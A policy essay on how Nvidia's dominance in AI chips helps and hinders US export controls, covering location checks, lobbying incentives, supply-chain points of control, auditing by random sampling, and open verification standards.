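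The requirement may still matter more than its size suggests, because concerns about diversion have centred on neoclouds such as Megaspeed.

### What Nvidia knows and officials don't

Epoch AI, which follows Nvidia's accounts closely, used a published model of the company's sales to estimate that it had sold 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. Huang had given a figure of six million, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately, so his figure amounted to three million GPUs. Epoch AI's estimate was about 15 per cent lower, and it couldn't fully explain the difference of 460,000 GPUs, which is more than twice as many chips as xAI's Colossus had in spring 2025.

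Nvidia discloses more about its sales than the other chip designers do. BIS can demand better records than the public gets, but its staff have to know what to ask for and notice when an answer is incomplete.

Officials face the same problem when they argue with Nvidia about what is feasible. When the company reportedly told congressional staff that location checks would need entirely new technology, few outsiders could confidently contradict it. A former Commerce official told CBS News about a meeting in which a senior staff member asked about the Chinese military's use of Nvidia's chips. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, allegedly replied that the man "didn't know what he was talking about" and called him "un-American". The official is anonymous, and Nvidia says that Teter is respectful. But such intimidation works better on officials who aren't sure of the technical facts.

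A dominant vendor can also delay a measure that officials want. Only Nvidia can change its designs or vouch for its cryptographic keys, so a government can't hire another firm to do either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to hardware controls is getting Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and AMD to adopt them, and that technical feasibility is a smaller one.

Location checks are closer to use than more ambitious controls. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Export controls and physical inspections are usable now, and software location checks need only more engineering. A tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's operations still needs research. Such a meter could help inspectors check whether a developer had trained a larger model than an agreement allowed. Ansari uses an estimate that leading chip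 companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms of this kind. A company that didn't want to build one could therefore easily blame a delay on the engineering.

### Punishing a company that so many others need

Officials can deter a company only with penalties it expects them to use. BIS could bar Nvidia from exporting, but allied countries would then lose their main supplier of AI chips, and American companies would struggle to equip their data centres abroad. Investors would also lose a great deal, which was probably part of why Trump pushed for Huang's reinstatement.

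Senator Tim Scott opened the December 2026 hearing by telling Huang that he didn't care "how indispensable you or others think you are", according to Hendrix. The Commerce Department would find it harder to act on that view. It could more believably threaten smaller penalties, such as refusing licences for one product or region, or making Nvidia pay for an outside monitor.

### A single point of failure and abuse

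If most of the world's AI computing power depends on one company's designs and software, a single fault in them can affect much of it. Ansari thinks even a hostile government would struggle to tamper with thousands of chips one by one. The greater danger is that it could insert a backdoor during design or at the factory and compromise an entire production run. Customers who used several vendors' chips would be better protected, unless the attacker got into TSMC, which makes chips for most of those vendors.

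Nvidia itself could also abuse its position. Sastry and colleagues mention that chip producers could use remote enforcement to punish violations of their terms of service. With that power, Nvidia could threaten a customer who criticised it or bought from AMD. There is no public evidence that it does this, and Nvidia opposes remote disabling. But Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia operating data from customers who may be considering a competitor's products.

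Governments could also misuse a dominant vendor, since a president who wanted to cut off a foreign country or a domestic opponent would need to pressure only one company. Ansari calls the main objection to remote disabling "political, not technical", because many states wouldn't let another country hold such power over them. That view understates the risk from hackers. One proposal would require several governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details.

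In 2024 Sastry and colleagues observed that the companies controlling compute didn't seem to use their power for political purposes, "though perhaps they will in the future". Nvidia has since become much more active in politics, but mainly to protect its sales.

### Why a dominant company lobbies more

Market share affects lobbying. Suppose a proposed rule would cost the chip industry $10 billion, divided among companies in proportion to their sales, and a $5 million lobbying effort would reduce the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point. The effort would save the industry an expected $100 million, but it happens only if someone pays for it.

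| Company's share of sales | Gain from the effort | Gain after paying $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $80 million | $75 million |
| 20% | $20 million | $15 million |
| 5% | $5 million | Nothing |

The company with 80 per cent of sales doesn't need anyone's help, but the company with 5 per cent only breaks even, so it has no reason to act alone. In an industry of twenty companies that size, each would be happy for the others to pay. They could share the cost through a trade association, but every member would still be tempted not to contribute.

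The dominant company would also keep spending for longer. Suppose each further $5 million achieves half as much as the last. The company with 80 per cent would gain $80 million, $40 million, $20 million and $10 million from its first four rounds of spending and break even on the fifth. It would therefore spend $20 million and cut the rule's chances by almost 1.9 points, while a company with 20 per cent would stop after $10 million, having cut them by 1.5 points.

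Replacing one dominant company with a few large ones might therefore not reduce lobbying much. Having many small companies would reduce it much more, but that is unlikely in an industry where Nvidia's main competitors include Google and Amazon.

In practice, rules cost some companies a larger share of their sales than others. Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act because it would have given them priority over Chinese buyers for chips. A market with several powerful companies may produce as much lobbying as a market with one dominant vendor, but more of it will support the rules.

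Some compliance costs are also fixed. Nvidia could easily afford a tracking system that costs $100 million to develop, but the expense would ruin a start-up with $50 million in sales. A dominant company may therefore favour a rule that it can already meet, particularly if officials adopt its system as the standard. This could help explain why Nvidia became more cooperative once Fleet Intelligence was on sale, though the scandal over Megaspeed and the likely passage of the bills are more obvious reasons.

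### The eighteen months before Nvidia required location checks

The dispute over location checks supports both sides of the argument. The Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025. About seven months later, Nvidia confirmed that it had working tracking software, but it took almost another year to require any customers to use it. Engineering therefore accounts for at most seven of the roughly eighteen months, and perhaps much less, since Nvidia may have started earlier.

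Once Nvidia decided to act, it didn't have to wait for anyone. It announced a worldwide requirement for one class of buyer in one paragraph of a press release, while BIS would have until December 2027 to finish a rule under the Chip Security Act.

Ansari's April 2026 analysis suggests that companies can't voluntarily adopt mechanisms that need new hardware or cooperation between firms, and it doesn't include location tracking among the mechanisms they can adopt. Nvidia needed neither new hardware nor other firms' cooperation for location tracking, because its chips already had keys and it controlled enough of the market to act alone. This is good evidence that a dominant vendor makes compute easier to govern once that vendor is willing.

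But Nvidia became willing only under heavy pressure from Congress, and it still chose which customers to include and could drop the requirement if political attention moved elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues warned against letting cloud companies decide who gets large amounts of computing power, because they profit from providing it. A chip seller that checks its own customers has the same conflict of interest.

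Compute might have been easier to govern with several equal competitors, because one of them could have offered location checks early to win export licences and shown officials that the checks were practical. AMD was in a position to try this, but in September 2026 it was asking for changes to the bill along with Nvidia. Independent researchers did more to show that the checks were practical when they demonstrated delay checks on Nvidia's H100s.

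### What changes as other chips gain share

Estimates of Nvidia's lead depend heavily on whether they include chips that companies make for themselves. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) gives Nvidia about 90 per cent of the accelerator market. Hindustan Times cites Epoch AI figures that give Nvidia 62.5 per cent of the computing power shipped between April and June 2026, and Google 25.4 per cent.

Nvidia's share could fall quickly. If Google's shipments doubled while Nvidia's grew by a fifth and everyone else's stayed the same, Nvidia would have about 54 per cent and Google 37 per cent.

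Amazon says its chip business would bring in more than $25 billion a year as a separate company, according to Mint's *Nvidia’s trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in*. AMD's data-centre revenue more than doubled to $6.7 billion in its then-latest quarter, about 7 per cent of the $92 billion that analysts expected Nvidia to report. The Amazon and AMD figures include ordinary processors as well as AI chips. Huxiu reports that about 150 companies are working on more than 200 AI chip designs, though few are likely to reach a scale that matters for policy.

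The table shows how each company's growth would affect American controls.

| Company | Recent size | Effect on control if it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25.4% of computing power shipped, April–June 2026 | Small while it keeps most chips in its own data centres |
| Amazon | Over $25 billion a year from all its chips | Similar to Google |
| AMD | $6.7 billion in data-centre revenue in a quarter | Officials need a second maker's records and keys |
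| Huawei | 572,000 accelerators shipped in China, January–June 2026 | Chips largely outside American control |

Google and Amazon know where their chips are as long as they run the chips themselves. But Google first delivered TPU systems to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, and expects most of the revenue from such sales in 2027, according to the investor Tunguz. Fleet Intelligence works only on Nvidia's products, so Google will need its own way to check where the chips it sells go.

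A more divided market would be harder for outsiders to measure. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon, and Google doesn't publish its TPU volumes. BIS could solve this problem by requiring every chip designer to report.

BIS's performance limits already apply to powerful chips from any company, including AMD chips and TPUs. Nvidia's decline would therefore mainly weaken measures that depend on Nvidia's own decisions.

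Analysts expect Chinese-made accelerators to supply 90 per cent of China's market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Washington can restrict the machines and memory Huawei needs, but it can't make Huawei add a location check or hand over sales records. The US would lose little control if customers moved from Nvidia to Google, but much more if countries outside China moved to Huawei.

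### Other points of control

Advanced packaging is a more concentrated step in the supply chain than AI chip design. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives advanced packaging a score of 8,100, because TSMC has roughly 90 per cent of the market. High-bandwidth memory, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply, scores 4,174. Epoch AI's figures for computing power would give AI chip design a score of about 4,600, but *Artificial Intelligence* puts Nvidia's share of accelerators at 86 per cent, which would give at least 7,400.

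| Point of control | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Limiting new factories for advanced chips | Doesn't affect existing chips |
| TSMC | Counting chips from nearly all the large American designers | Doesn't know the final buyer |
| Memory makers | Checking chip counts and limiting Huawei's output | Don't know the final buyer |
| Nvidia | Identifying chips and their first buyers | Profits from more sales |
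| Large data centres | Seeing who uses the chips and cutting them off | Secret or hostile sites |

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits. Its sales determine where companies can build new factories, so controls on those sales are powerful, but they take years to show results and can't help find a missing server. The United States would also find the controls easier to sustain if the Dutch government agreed to them.

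TSMC is probably the best place to count chips. It makes processors for Nvidia, AMD and Google, so its records would stay useful even if Nvidia lost much of its market. But moving the checks from Nvidia to TSMC would leave some of the same problems in place. TSMC is also a dominant company with customers to please, and it made dies that reached Huawei illicitly in 2023 and 2024.

Memory makers could provide a second count of chips. Each chip design needs a known amount of high-bandwidth memory, so officials could use a company's memory purchases to estimate how many chips it had made. The estimate would be rough, because companies stockpile memory and some of it is faulty.

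Large data centres are the best place to control how people use chips. Their operators know who their customers are, how long they rent and how much power they use. They can also cut off access quickly. Ansari cites research in which software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has properly tested this method on customers who disguise their work.

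Customers can also split a job between providers. A training run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations could become 58 jobs of 10²² operations each, all below a limit that the whole run would exceed. Data-centre companies would have to share some records to notice this, and customers may object to the sharing for good commercial reasons.

Enforcing the November 2026 rule on remote access requires records from individual data centres. Under the rule, BIS requires a licence to rent more than about 750 H100s to Chinese companies. That is less than 1/25,000 of the world's AI computing power, which was equivalent to about 20 million H100s in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Counts of national or worldwide sales could not reveal a violation that small.

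The best place to check also depends on how hostile the owner is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that watching data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, but that tracking chips from the factory is better for an agreement between rival states, because a government could build a secret data centre.

Officials can check these companies' records against each other. Suppose TSMC's records show that it made a million chips for Nvidia in a year. Nvidia's records show that it sold 990,000 and kept 8,000 in stock, while data centres and other registered owners report receiving only 940,000. Investigators would have 2,000 chips to ask Nvidia about and 50,000 to look for among server makers, distributors and customers. Some of those 50,000 would be in transit, but the comparison would show investigators where to start. It would also make it harder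 for any one company to report a false total.

### Ways to keep the technical advantages

A government could try to weaken Nvidia's political power by breaking it up or helping its competitors. Sastry and colleagues note that competition authorities have looked for ways to increase competition in parts of the supply chain. More competition between chip designers would not make compute much harder to govern if they kept using TSMC, but an antitrust case would take years, and BIS would learn nothing about chips from it. Four other measures would preserve more of Nvidia's usefulness while making officials less dependent on its goodwill.

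Nvidia would keep its sales records, but an outside auditor could compare them with the chips in data centres without inspecting every chip. Suppose a customer should have 10,000 chips and 5 per cent are missing. If the auditor picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is about 95 per cent, because 0.95⁶⁰ is roughly 0.05. If only 1 per cent are missing, the auditor needs to check about 300 for the same chance.

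The sample has to come from a complete list of chips, which an auditor should compile from the records of Nvidia, server makers and customs offices. Nvidia's first check of Megaspeed left out about 50,000 chips. BIS should choose the auditor, even if Nvidia pays, because a company that relies on Nvidia for repeat business may not check carefully.

If BIS had its own chip engineers, it could test Nvidia's claims in weeks instead of arguing about them for months. Teter alone earned $14.3 million in Nvidia's 2026 fiscal year, according to CBS News, which is more than the ten extra employees BIS would need under the Chip Security Act are estimated to cost up to 2031. BIS can't match industry salaries, and some of its engineers would probably leave for Nvidia after a few years. It could reduce that problem by borrowing specialists from government laboratories and paying university researchers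 to try to break proposed checks.

An open verification standard would specify how a chip proves its identity and answers a location check, so one system could work with chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and others. Each Nvidia chip would keep its secret key, and Nvidia would publish the information others need to check its signatures. BIS or an independent body could then run the landmark servers that time the chips' replies. Officials would still need Nvidia to vouch for new chips, but they wouldn't have to trust its report of where those chips are.

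Fleet Intelligence is only partly open, since Nvidia runs the service that receives the data. Ansari describes a proposal for more secure chips that would use OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open designs for the component that checks a device's software. Open designs let independent experts look for flaws and spare smaller chipmakers the cost of designing their own. But large companies can often afford to send the most people to standards meetings, so Nvidia could still strongly influence the details. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that chipmakers would prefer one international standard to different rules in each country, which might give even Nvidia a reason to help.

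A statute can require companies to keep records of each chip, report failed checks and give officials the technical information they need. Nvidia couldn't then end the checks by changing its own policy, and a friendly president couldn't repeal the duties at the company's request. Congress should apply these duties to any chip above a given performance level, so that they still apply if customers move to other suppliers.

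Technical limits written into law would become outdated, as the H20 showed, so Congress would do better to set companies' obligations in the statute and let BIS update the limits. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act leaves much more than technical limits to the Commerce Department, including whether companies must report failed checks. If that text became law, Nvidia would have good reason to shift its lobbying from Congress to the department, where Teter has had regular contact with the senior officials. BIS would then need engineers who could respond to his arguments.
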